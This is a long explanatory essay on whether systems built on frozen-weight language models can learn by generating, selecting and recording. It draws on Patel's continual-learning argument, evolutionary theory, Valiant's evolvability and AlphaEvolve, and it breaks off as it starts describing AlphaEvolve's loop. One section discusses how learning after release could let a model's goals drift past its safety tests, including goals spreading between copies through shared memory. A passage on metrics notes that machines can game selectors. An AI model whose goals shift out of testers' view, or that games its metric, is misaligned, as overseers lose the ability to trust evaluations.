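# Can a System of Frozen AI Models Learn by Generating, Selecting and Recording?

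## The claim that a model with fixed weights cannot learn

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training and normally leave unchanged after release. Because the weights no longer change, many researchers and commentators hold that a released model cannot learn. But engineers build systems in which such a model proposes solutions to a problem, a test scores them, and the software keeps the better ones and shows them to the model again. Such a system can improve while the weights stay fixed. Whether that improvement is learning, and whether the model or the system is doing it, depends partly on how the words are defined. The answer also affects forecasts of how soon AI could do most office work, and how much people can infer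 from a safety test of a model about the system around it.

### Weights, training and the context window

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and the weight of each connection sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random. In training, software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This update is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error and η for the size of the step. After an enormous number of these steps, developers usually adjust the weights further so that the model behaves acceptably, and then release it. From then on the weights are frozen, which means that the computers serving the model to users read the weights but never change them.

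Only the input changes from one message to the next. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user attached. When the user replies, the software appends the reply and runs the same network over the longer text, so a correction affects the next answer only by changing the input. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, says that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Memory features also change only the input. If Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a user, it is because the software stored notes from earlier chats in a separate database and can add them to the context.

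Developers could update the weights after every conversation, but they have good reasons not to. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer points out that a model that updated on every user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt, since hostile users could train it to be racist.

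A model with fixed weights can still pick up something new within a single context. If a user defines three invented words and then uses them, the model will usually understand. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. The weights stay the same, but the trained network's output depends on the examples in its input, so new examples lead to new output. The effect ends when the text leaves the context window.

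### Patel's argument, and what he holds now

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In a 2025 essay for the podcast, he called the lack of continual learning, or learning after release, a "huge huge problem". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that the rating never rose. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting. A model would also start making good suggestions a few paragraphs into an essay, once he had rewritten its bad ones, but it lost everything it had picked up about his taste when the session ended.

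Patel argued by analogy that keeping notes would not let the model learn. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and leaves notes on what went wrong for the next pupil to read before trying to play without any practice. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone that way. He also gave a practical example. The coding tool Claude Code periodically compresses a long session into a summary, and afterwards it would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

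He therefore argued for longer timelines than many of his guests did. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) questioned why AI companies were paying to train so many separate skills into their models beforehand if they were close to a human-like learner.

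Patel put the claim in its strongest form in June 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he wrote that continual learning of the useful kind "requires going back to the weights", and in a footnote he denied that you can "accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes". Part of his reasoning concerns storage. Meta's model Llama 3 70B builds up about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, while its weights store about 0.075 bits per token of training text, a ratio of roughly 35 million to one. A context cannot grow at that rate for a whole career, and Patel thinks that compression is part of what makes knowledge general.

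The same essay contains an argument against Patel's view. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become useful, and if six months of work fitted into the context window, the model's weights would not need to change. Others in the field are similarly divided. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected larger systems to end up indistinguishable from human learners "for free". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to the 2025 essay, thought the gap was one of degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, while current AIs judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each piece of feedback.

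Patel has since dropped the long timelines, though he still thinks that models cannot learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that missing learning abilities hold the models back, and remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He now expects AI to speed up AI research first, because that field has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as a new model's prediction error on text it has not seen. He expects the missing abilities to follow from that faster research.

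The premise rests on one person's experience with a handful of editorial tasks and on an analogy that favours it. The analogy is to playing the saxophone, a bodily skill that text captures badly, whereas a computer program is itself text that any recipient can run. Patel partly concedes this difference when he calls written summaries brittle "in domains outside of software engineering".

### From "cannot learn" to "less dangerous"

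Some people go further and treat the inability to learn as a reason for calm. One possible argument is that only a general intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that the inability to learn makes general intelligence less likely. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 report by a professional association of AI researchers, in which 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report lists continual learning and memory among the limitations behind such doubts. Patel's change of mind counts against this argument, because he now thinks a model that cannot learn on the job may still help to build one that can.

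Testing offers a different reason. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a government institute checking a model for dangerous abilities examines a fixed object, so the result stays valid until the next version comes out. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series about LLM agents, warns that if a model could keep learning, its goals might shift after release, and earlier tests would be a poorer guide to the model people actually use. Frozen weights look safer, but the same post lists shared memory banks among the ways goals might spread between copies of a model, and a memory bank can change while the weights stay fixed. The test results therefore apply to the model, and they extend to the whole system only if the testers also examined whatever the model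 will read in use.

### What counts as learning

If learning means a change in a model's weights, then a model with fixed weights cannot learn, by definition. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly defines continual learning as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after training, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses an even stricter definition. Even if a model cannot learn in this sense, it does not follow that nothing will get better at its job, which is the conclusion Patel's argument needs. He wants a video editor who improves, and it should not matter to him whether the improvement is in the weights or elsewhere.

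In the usual textbook definition, from Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns when its performance P at some class of tasks T improves with experience E. For a spam filter, T is sorting mail, P is the share of messages it sorts correctly, and E is the mail that users have already marked. The definition does not restrict where the program stores the change, which could be in weights or in a file.

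His definition is also very broad. A program that records every answer it receives and looks it up when the same question comes up again improves with experience, at least on those questions. The definition also allows T to be a single puzzle, or the gain to last only a minute. So it shows only that frozen weights do not prevent a system from learning.

### The system in symbols

A generate-and-select system repeatedly proposes variants, scores them and builds later proposals on what it kept. The generator proposes the variants, and here it is usually a language model with frozen weights. The selector is the test, score or environment that determines which variants the system keeps or reuses. The record is everything kept from earlier attempts that can affect later ones, including programs, scores, notes and sometimes the agent's own code. The system is these three parts together with the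 fixed rules that connect them.

Let S be the record at some moment. One round then goes as follows:

- the generator draws a candidate x from the distribution G(x | S);
- the selector returns a score h(x);
- a fixed rule U turns the old record into a new one, S′ = U(S, x, h(x)).

The weights are part of G, and the loop never changes them. But once S has been updated to S′, the next candidate comes from G(x | S′), which is generally a different distribution from G(x | S). The system's outputs can therefore change while the model stays the same. They may not improve, because if h rewards the wrong thing, the outputs will drift towards it. By contrast, independent sampling draws many candidates from the same prompt and keeps the best. It never passes S to the generator, so the ten-thousandth candidate comes from the same distribution as the first.

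The division into weights and stored material comes from *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Duke University. The paper defines the policy of an LLM system, the rule by which the system acts, as a pair π = (π_θ, π_S), where π_θ is the model with its weights θ and π_S is a store of lasting artefacts such as tools, code, memories and structured knowledge. An update rule may change either or both after each episode, and the paper calls the whole process "continual learning". This section concerns the case where π_θ never changes.

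Their running example shows that a record can contain programs as well as notes. A company's agent computes response times from server logs, and it starts to fail when an update renames a field in the logs. Retraining the model would be expensive and might damage other abilities, while with only a written note about the failure, the model would have to work out a fix again each time. They propose that the system write a small program that reads the new format, test it, and store it only if it passes. The next day the agent runs the stored program. They also warn that a record can become less useful if software keeps appending text to it, because it fills up with unverified material and the gains shrink. All this is a proposal and a way of describing systems, and only experiments can settle whether a changing π_S can do as much as a changing π_θ.

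### Four tests

Mitchell's definition is very broad, so this report also applies the same four, more specific tests to each system. Each test excludes something that a sceptic could reasonably refuse to call learning, though the four are not an established standard.

The test for retention is whether an improvement outlasts the episode that produced it. This test directly addresses Patel's complaint about sessions. In-context learning passes only if something carries the gain into a later session, because otherwise the gain disappears with the context.

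The test for dependence on the record is whether the improvement disappears when someone removes the record. A system might do better in its hundredth round because it has had a hundred chances, or because its operators have given it more computing time. To rule out these explanations, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. If the system performs just as well with an empty record, the improvement did not come from experience.

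Accumulation means that later improvements build on earlier ones. A program that samples a thousand answers and saves the best to a file keeps that answer for as long as the file exists, but the other answers did not help produce it. People who learn arithmetic later use it in algebra. A process that never builds on its earlier results in this way looks more like random sampling with storage than like learning.

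The transfer test is whether the improvement helps on tasks that played no part in selection. A stored solution to one puzzle is useful, but memorising it would not make someone better at other puzzles. This is probably the hardest test for a system with frozen weights, and it comes closest to what Patel means by a skill. A system may well pass the other three tests and fail this one, in which case it has improved at only one problem.

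### An example with three steps

Suppose a solution needs three particular steps, and on each try the generator has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. Under independent sampling, it must get all three right in the same try. The chance of that is (1/100)³, or one in a million, so finding a solution takes 1,000,000 tries on average.

If the system instead keeps each correct step and works on the next, each step takes about 100 tries, or about 300 in total. (If each try attempts all the missing steps at once, and the selector marks every step separately, the average drops to about 183.) The generator's weights and its skill at each step stay the same, but the chance that a try at all the missing steps will finish the solution rises from one in a million to 1 in 10,000 once the record holds one step, and to 1 in 100 once it holds two. With k steps, each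 of probability p, independent sampling takes (1/p)^k tries on average and the cumulative search takes k/p, so the gap widens quickly as problems get longer. For ten steps at 1 in 100, independent sampling takes 10²⁰ tries and the cumulative search takes 1,000.

All of this depends on a selector that can score partial progress. If it can only check whether the finished solution works, a candidate with two correct steps gets the same zero as a candidate with none, so the system has no basis for choosing which steps to keep and again needs about a million tries. A list of failures would help a little. If each step had exactly 100 equally likely options, never repeating a failed combination would reduce the average to about 500,000 tries. Partial scores are also useless without a record, because finding that the last candidate had the first step right does not help if the next one starts from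 nothing.

The cumulative version easily passes three of the tests if the software saves the record between sessions. It keeps the steps it has found, deleting them returns the odds to one in a million, and the search for the last step starts from the other two. The example doesn't test transfer, because it contains only one problem. The three correct steps might be useless for the next problem, or one of them might be a general method.

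Partial scores can be hard to get in practice, and when a selector marks a wrong step as right, the system builds on the mistake. This is why Greenblatt's point about judging one's own work matters. Cindy Wu made a similar objection to Patel's November essay, which Patel took up in his reply. Wu argued that somebody has to define a metric before a machine can improve on it, and that defining one the machine cannot game takes most of the effort. Prediction error on unseen text is a convenient metric because a computer can measure it at any time and small gains show up. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026 gives examples of difficult cases, including winning an election and building a business, where the result may take months or years to arrive and nobody can rerun the attempt a thousand times to find out which step was right.

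## Natural selection as a learning algorithm

Natural selection improves organisms by generating, selecting and recording. The generator is the copying of genes, whose occasional errors make offspring differ slightly from their parents. The selector is the environment, in which some offspring leave more descendants than others. The record is the population's genes, because descendants inherit the ones that made the difference. Copying errors occur regardless of what an organism needs, yet this process produced eyes and wings. If it counts as learning, a system can learn even when its generator has no information about the task. Two formal arguments that it does count appeared in 2009, one from probability theory and one from the theory of machine learning.

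### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. Let p(i) be the share of a population that belongs to type i, and f(i) the fitness of that type, meaning how many offspring its members leave on average. If nothing but selection is at work, the type's share in the next generation is

p′(i) = p(i) f(i) / f̄,

where f̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population. Types with above-average fitness grow and the others shrink. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives the probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ once some evidence E has come in:

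P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E).

Both formulas multiply an old share by a measure of success and divide by the average success, so that the new shares add up to one. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched them term by term, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi independently found the same match.

| Selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of type i now, p(i) | Probability of hypothesis i before the evidence, P(Hᵢ) |
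| Fitness of type i, f(i) | Probability of the evidence if hypothesis i is true, P(E &#124; Hᵢ) |
| Mean fitness, f̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| Share of type i in the next generation, p′(i) | Probability of hypothesis i after the evidence, P(Hᵢ &#124; E) |

Suppose that 10% of a population carries a variant with fitness 1.5 and everyone else has fitness 1.0. Mean fitness is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.05, so the variant's share in the next generation is 0.15/1.05, or 14.3%. It then rises to 20.0%, 27.3%, 36.0%, 45.8% and, in the sixth generation, 55.9%. Now suppose a gambler thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin is loaded to land heads three times in four, and a 90% chance that it is fair. A head is 1.5 times as likely from the loaded coin (0.75 against 0.5), so the gambler's 10% should become 14.3% after one head and 55.9% after six heads in a row. The two sequences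 match at every step because only the ratio of the fitnesses, or of the likelihoods, affects the result.

Harper treats Bayes' rule as formally a special case of the replicator equation, because the fitness of a type can depend on how common the other types are, whereas the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how many people believe another. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026), Shalizi himself insisted that "Bayesian updating also follows the replicator equation" and not the reverse. Many things that grow in proportion to their size follow the same equation. If a saver has two accounts that pay 5% and 2% interest, the share of the money in the better account rises each year exactly as the equation describes, but few people would say that the accounts are learning.

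Researchers still use the Bayesian reading. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) extended it to selection that acts on groups as well as individuals. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) applies it to game theory, where it treats the change in shares as the Bayesian update. In some earlier models, the players themselves reasoned by Bayes' rule and selection acted on them in the usual way.

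### What mutation supplies

Selection alone can only choose among types that already exist. If p(i) is zero, then p′(i) is zero too, however fit the type would be. In the example, the variant with fitness 1.5 makes up 99.7% of the population after twenty generations, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. A third variant with fitness 2.0 would do better, but if no individual carries it, selection cannot produce it. Similarly, if a Bayesian gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability.

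Mutation adds the missing types. Let Q(j→i) be the fraction of type j's offspring that turn out to be type i. The equation with mutation, which biologists call the replicator–mutator equation, is

p′(i) = Σⱼ p(j) f(j) Q(j→i) / f̄.

If a mutation now gives one individual in a million a fitness of 2.0, the ratio of that type to the 1.5 type grows by a third every generation. The new type reaches half the population in about 48 generations, provided the first few carriers do not die out by chance. Mutation acts on whatever selection has kept, so the next improvement starts from this one. The saver's two accounts never produce a third, so they lack the accumulation that makes evolution look like more than sorting existing options.

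Adding mutation breaks the exact match with Bayes' rule. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, and Iacovacci divide each generation into two steps: selection, which is a Bayesian update, and mutation, which then moves some of the probability from each type to its neighbours. Statisticians tracking a ship by radar also alternate between two steps. They sharpen their estimate of its position with each reading, and between readings they spread the estimate out because the ship has moved. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* likewise matches mutation to this second step, called prediction. Unlike the spreading in radar tracking, which accounts for the ship's movement, mutation occurs even when the environment doesn't change.

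Iacovacci concludes that evolution is better understood as causal inference than as learning, at least for asexual organisms in a stable environment. Each mutation resembles a small experiment in which the mutant offspring is the treated case and the parent is its matched control, and selection retains the changes that did no harm. He splits the change in mean fitness into the effect of selection, which equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, and the average effect of mutations. In the example above, the variance is 0.0225, so selection raises the mean from 1.05 to about 1.071 in the first generation. The mutation term is usually negative because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. Above a mutation rate called the error threshold, selection can no longer maintain the fittest type.

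His argument counts against the Bayesian reading more than against learning in general. By Mitchell's definition, a process that tests changes and keeps the ones that help is improving with experience, whether or not each step follows Bayes' rule. Iacovacci raises a broader objection, that much of the change in DNA is neutral or due to chance, so a gene can become common without being useful.

### One equation for selection and gradient descent

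Iacovacci's two-part formula is a case of the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology. It splits the change in the average of any trait θ as follows:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

Here w is relative fitness, that is, fitness divided by its mean. The covariance measures how far the average moves because carriers of some trait values leave more offspring, and the expectation measures how far it moves because offspring differ from their parents. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rearranges this into a general form that also covers most of the methods engineers use to train neural networks:

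Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is the slope of performance, so it points towards improvement. The metric M determines how far a given force moves each parameter, b covers other contributions to the change, such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In plain gradient descent, the parameters are the network's weights, f is −∇L and M is the step size η, which gives the training rule θ ← θ − η∇L. In natural selection, the parameters are traits and M is the table of their variances and covariances. A trait that does not vary in the population cannot respond to selection, however useful a change would be. Bayes' rule also fits this form, with the relative likelihood of each hypothesis in place of relative fitness.

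Anyone who accepts gradient descent as learning therefore cannot reject natural selection merely because its equation looks different. But Frank acknowledges that the law assumes little, calling it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". As an identity, it holds for every population, including one that is dying out, so it cannot show whether selection can find something useful in a reasonable time. That requires a theory that defines the task and counts the steps.

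### Valiant's theory of what can evolve

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, had already done this for machine learning. In 1984 he proposed a definition of learnability now called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A class of rules is PAC-learnable if an algorithm can find a nearly correct rule from a moderate number of examples in a moderate amount of time. Here "moderate" means growing like a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² for n variables, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. For 50 variables, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about a million billion.

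Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, applied the same standard to evolution. An organism faces conditions x, each a list of n yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of n proteins is present. For every x there is a best response c(x), equal to +1 or −1, and the organism's genes produce some response r(x). Its performance is

Perf(r) = Σₓ D(x) c(x) r(x),

where D(x) is how often condition x occurs. A perfect organism scores 1, one that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

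The model has three parts. The representation is the range of response rules that a genome can encode. The mutation algorithm takes the current genome and produces a limited number of variants. Selection tests each variant on a sample of experiences and compares its average score with the parent's. If some variants beat the parent by a set margin, one of them becomes the next parent. If none does, the next parent is a variant that scored about the same, which can be an unchanged copy. A class of best responses is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process has a high probability of getting arbitrarily close to any member of the class using a moderate number of generations, variants and experiences.

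Valiant proved that some useful classes meet this standard. Suppose an organism should switch on a gene only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and all combinations of proteins are equally common. Mutation can add one protein to the list of requirements, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about n² variants. A gene that is always on is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Requiring protein 4, which is irrelevant, reduces the error rate to 1/2 because the gene is off more often. Swapping protein 4 for protein 1 reduces it to 3/8, adding protein 2 to 1/8, and adding protein 3 to zero. Each step improves the average score enough for selection to detect, so the process works like the search in the three-step example with a selector that can score partial progress.

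The result also covers conditions that no ancestor met. With 50 proteins there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a lineage samples only a tiny fraction of them, but the guarantee applies to performance over all of them, weighted by how often they occur. This is generalisation to new cases of the same kind, not transfer to a different task. Evolution, as Valiant models it, is also a learning algorithm by the definition used in computational learning theory. He proved that anything evolvable in his sense is PAC-learnable, because a learning program can run the evolutionary process on labelled examples.

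Valiant suggests that evolution over longer periods goes through a series of stages, and that the outcome of one stage can make the next target reachable. His guarantee holds from any starting genome, so a lineage can begin a new stage with the genome it already has. His theorems don't show whether real organisms had such convenient sequences of targets.

### What can be learned but not evolved

Valiant's model restricts evolution to total scores. An organism's successes and failures together determine how many descendants it leaves, and nothing else about them influences the next mutation. An ordinary learning program, by contrast, can use the details of an individual example it got wrong to correct itself.

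In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of rules is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlational queries, as Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. These are a narrower kind of statistical query, which lets a learner ask for averages over examples without seeing the examples themselves. A correlational query asks only how well a proposed rule agrees with the correct one, to within some tolerance. It is easy to show that evolvable classes can be learned this way, because Valiant's selection needs only estimates of performance, and each estimate answers a correlational query. To prove the converse, Feldman designed a mutation algorithm that imitates the queries, so that selection in effect supplies the answers.

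*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) explains that the power of evolution depends on how performance is measured, and a more informative score lets more things evolve. If responses can be graded numbers and the score penalises the square of the error, evolution can match learners that use the full range of statistical queries. For a known mix of conditions, it can do so without passing through a worse state, so a lineage could adapt to a changed environment without first losing what it had. Varun Kanade showed that if organisms can combine their genomes through sex, evolution can use parallel queries and so may need fewer generations.

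Parity functions show where the limit lies. A parity function depends on a hidden subset of the variables and gives +1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and −1 otherwise. Suppose an organism has four variables and the hidden subset is {1, 3, 4}. If all four variables are "yes", three of those in the subset are "yes", so the function gives +1. If variable 4 changes to "no", only two are left, and the function gives −1. A learner who sees these two cases knows that variable 4 belongs to the subset. The problem is easy even with random examples, because each example gives a linear equation with one unknown for each variable, and a learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. For 20 variables, slightly more than 20 examples are usually enough.

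Average scores give almost no help with this problem. When all conditions are equally common, a parity rule based on the wrong subset agrees with the correct one exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one variable. Every wrong subset therefore scores zero, and selection has no basis for preferring one to another. Other kinds of rule do little better. No rule can have a correlation above 0.1 with more than 100 different parity functions, so a query with a tolerance of 0.1 may eliminate as few as 100 candidates. With 20 variables there are about a million candidates, which in the worst case require more than 10,000 queries. With 50 variables, the worst case is about 10 trillion queries. Parity functions are therefore not evolvable under any representation, even though they can be learned from examples.

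Seeing individual examples stops being an advantage if even a modest fraction of the answers are wrong at random. Gaussian elimination then fails, and most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for learning parity from such noisy data. Reyzin writes that gradient descent, simulated annealing and most other standard methods of machine learning have versions that use only statistical queries. Like evolution, these versions cannot learn parity efficiently. Anyone who says that evolution doesn't learn, on the grounds that it cannot find parity functions, would have to say much the same about the usual way of training a neural network.

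### Doing nearly as well as the best type in hindsight

A different argument uses a forecasting method called multiplicative weights. Suppose an investor spreads money over several funds. After each round, the investor multiplies each fund's weight by a factor that reflects how well the fund did, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If we replace funds with types and use fitness as the factor, this is the replicator equation again. Computer scientists value the method because its regret, the average shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight, shrinks towards zero even if conditions change unpredictably.

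Let p(i) be type i's starting share of the population and F(i) the product of its fitness over T generations. The whole population grows by the factor Σ p(i) F(i), which is at least p(g) F(g) for any type g. If g started at 10%, the population ends up at least a tenth as large as it would have been if every founder had been type g. A factor of ten amounts to about 2.3% growth per generation over a hundred generations and about 0.23% over a thousand, so the per-generation disadvantage of not knowing the best type in advance shrinks with time. *Making the most of potential* proves a result of this kind for asexual populations under any sequence of changing fitnesses.

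Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani found a similar pattern in sexual populations, in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014). Mating breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so selection cannot simply multiply whole genomes. They showed that when selection is weak, the variants of each gene become more or less common as if the gene were a player choosing among them by multiplicative weights. All the players in this game receive the same payoff, which is the organism's fitness.

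These guarantees compare the population with the best type present at the start. They do not cover types that mutation has yet to produce, so they support retention better than accumulation. Of the four tests, transfer is the hardest for them to support, because doing well on average in past environments may not help in a new one.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry took up that problem in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). They pointed out that genes also affect how an organism develops, and therefore which changes in its body a random mutation is likely to cause. Suppose selection has often favoured longer front legs and longer back legs together. Selection can then favour genes that link the two, so that later mutations tend to lengthen or shorten all four legs at once. A lineage with such links would have recorded something about the structure of past environments, and might adapt faster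 to a new environment with the same structure. Iacovacci summarises their view as saying that a more complex evolving system has a greater capacity to learn. Much of the support comes from computer simulations of gene networks, so it is more certain that this can happen than how often it happens in nature.

### How slow selection is

Even if selection is a learning algorithm, it may be a poor one. Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues tested it against a Bayesian alternative in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2023). They used the Moran model, in which a population of fixed size changes by one birth and one death at a time. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, while deaths are random. Their population had 1,000 members, initially half type A and half type B, and A was twice as fit. They treated the share of A as the population's confidence that A was the fitter type.

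Their Bayesian program kept a separate probability for the same question. At every step it calculated which mixture of A and B would be most informative, let one birth and one death happen in a population with that mixture, and updated its probability from the result. Over 12,000 runs, its average confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the Moran model. The Bayesian program's confidence also varied much more from run to run. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that slow, steady change may protect a real population from settling on the wrong type too early.

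The hundredfold gap is weaker evidence about learning than it appears. Replacing everyone in a population of 1,000 takes about 1,000 births, so 10,000 steps are only about ten generations. The Bayesian program could also reset the population to any mixture, and it started with a description of the only two possibilities. When the methods were compared on identifying the fitter type, the Moran model did better than a Bayesian program that chose mixtures at random. The Moran model also left out mutation, so the comparison covered only how quickly each method could choose between two existing types.

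### What is lost at death

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes a different complaint about efficiency. It argues against the idea that AI abilities will jump suddenly because human abilities once did. Animals learn throughout their lives, but in most species nearly everything they have learned disappears when they die, and only the slight change in the mix of genes carries over. Using a rough figure of two updates per second for twenty years, Pope estimates that a human brain makes more than a billion updates in one generation, while evolution makes one.

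Human culture changed this by preserving part of what people learn. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of it reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The comparison is loose because it treats a whole generation of selection, which acts on many genes and individuals at once, as a single update, but the argument about storage does not depend on the exact figure. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture provided a second record, one that could hold what individuals had learned, and Pope doubts that a sudden improvement in individual brains is needed to explain this growth.

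What a frozen language model picks up during a session is lost unless the software saves it, much as what an animal learns during its life is lost unless it is passed on. Saved notes resemble human culture in this way, but people who read a book or copy a craftsman change their own brains, while a frozen model's weights stay the same when it reads a note. Human history therefore shows how much a shared record can add to individuals who can already learn, but it does not settle what such a record can add to a model that stays the same.

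### Populations that stopped adapting

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that reproduce and compared several methods of inheritance. In one, each model wrote out the text of a program, the program trained a new model to write the same text, and copying mistakes acted as mutations. Only 5.5% of the starting model's offspring were exact copies. In a population of 100 with a fixed amount of computing power, that figure rose to 92% over 16 generations. Two mutations caused the increase, each by disabling two lines of the program in a way that made the next model train better.

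In another arrangement, the models inherited their weights directly, and each model wrote a short program that copied the weights and altered some of them at random. The same program contained a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection favoured models whose controllers played well. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The surviving models improved from 50% of trials correct to only 57–60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others survived because a mutation had turned the line that alters the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so every later copy was exact and these populations could no longer evolve.

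The results differed because mutation affected different parts of each system. Most of the program that each model wrote was copying code, so weight changes that altered the program usually damaged the model's ability to reproduce. Models that stopped mutating therefore gained an immediate advantage. When Hintze went back to using a text and confined most of the variation to the 64 letters that encoded the controller, a single lineage went from 47.5% to a perfect score in 107 steps. Parts of the text that were not under selection still decayed, including a list of facts that another lineage carried. The results show that variation, selection and inheritance can all be present without leading to much adaptation. They do not establish that text is always a better record than weights, because the models were very small and every generation in the text arrangement trained a new set of weights.

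The choice of selector caused another failure. In an early trial, Hintze selected only for speed of reproduction. A mutant that barely trained its offspring reproduced extremely fast, and in the seventeenth generation it supplied 99 of the 100 parents. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population went extinct one generation later.

### Blind and informed variation

Natural selection differs most from a system built around a language model in how it generates changes. Mutations in DNA are, to a first approximation, random with respect to their effects on fitness, so needing resistance to a drug does not make a bacterium more likely to produce the right mutation. The evolved patterns of development that Watson and Szathmáry describe can make some changes more likely than others, but only on the basis of past selection. A language model can read the program it is about to change,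 the error message and a description of the goal, and it has been trained on a large share of what people have written about similar problems. Hintze also describes the language model in systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, as the source of mutations rather than the thing that reproduces.

An informed generator can escape some of the limits on evolution. Feldman's theorem applies when only total scores affect the next variant. If the record also includes the individual test cases that a program failed, a language model can use them. For a parity function, it could treat the cases as linear equations and write a program that solves them by Gaussian elimination. If the software returns only a total score, the model learns no more from each test than evolution would, although it may still guess well because of what it already knows.

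That prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell where an improvement came from. If the generator's chance of success at each step in the three-step example rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the average number of tries falls from about 300 to 30 with a record and from a million to 1,000 without one. The record's advantage drops from more than 3,000-fold to about 33-fold, and it almost disappears when the generator is right nine times in ten. Mutations are not biased toward building eyes, so an eye's design must come from selection and inheritance. But when a language model produces a better program after a hundred rounds, the idea may already have been in its weights. Comparing runs with and without the record would test this.

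## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of programs

Google DeepMind ran that comparison on AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs. It announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and opened it to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). The four tests are easy to apply to AlphaEvolve because its parts are clearly separate. The generator is one or two Gemini models with frozen weights, the selector is a scoring program that the user writes, and the record is a database of programs.

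### Once round the loop

A user provides a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function h that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with a program that trains a small neural network to recognise images.

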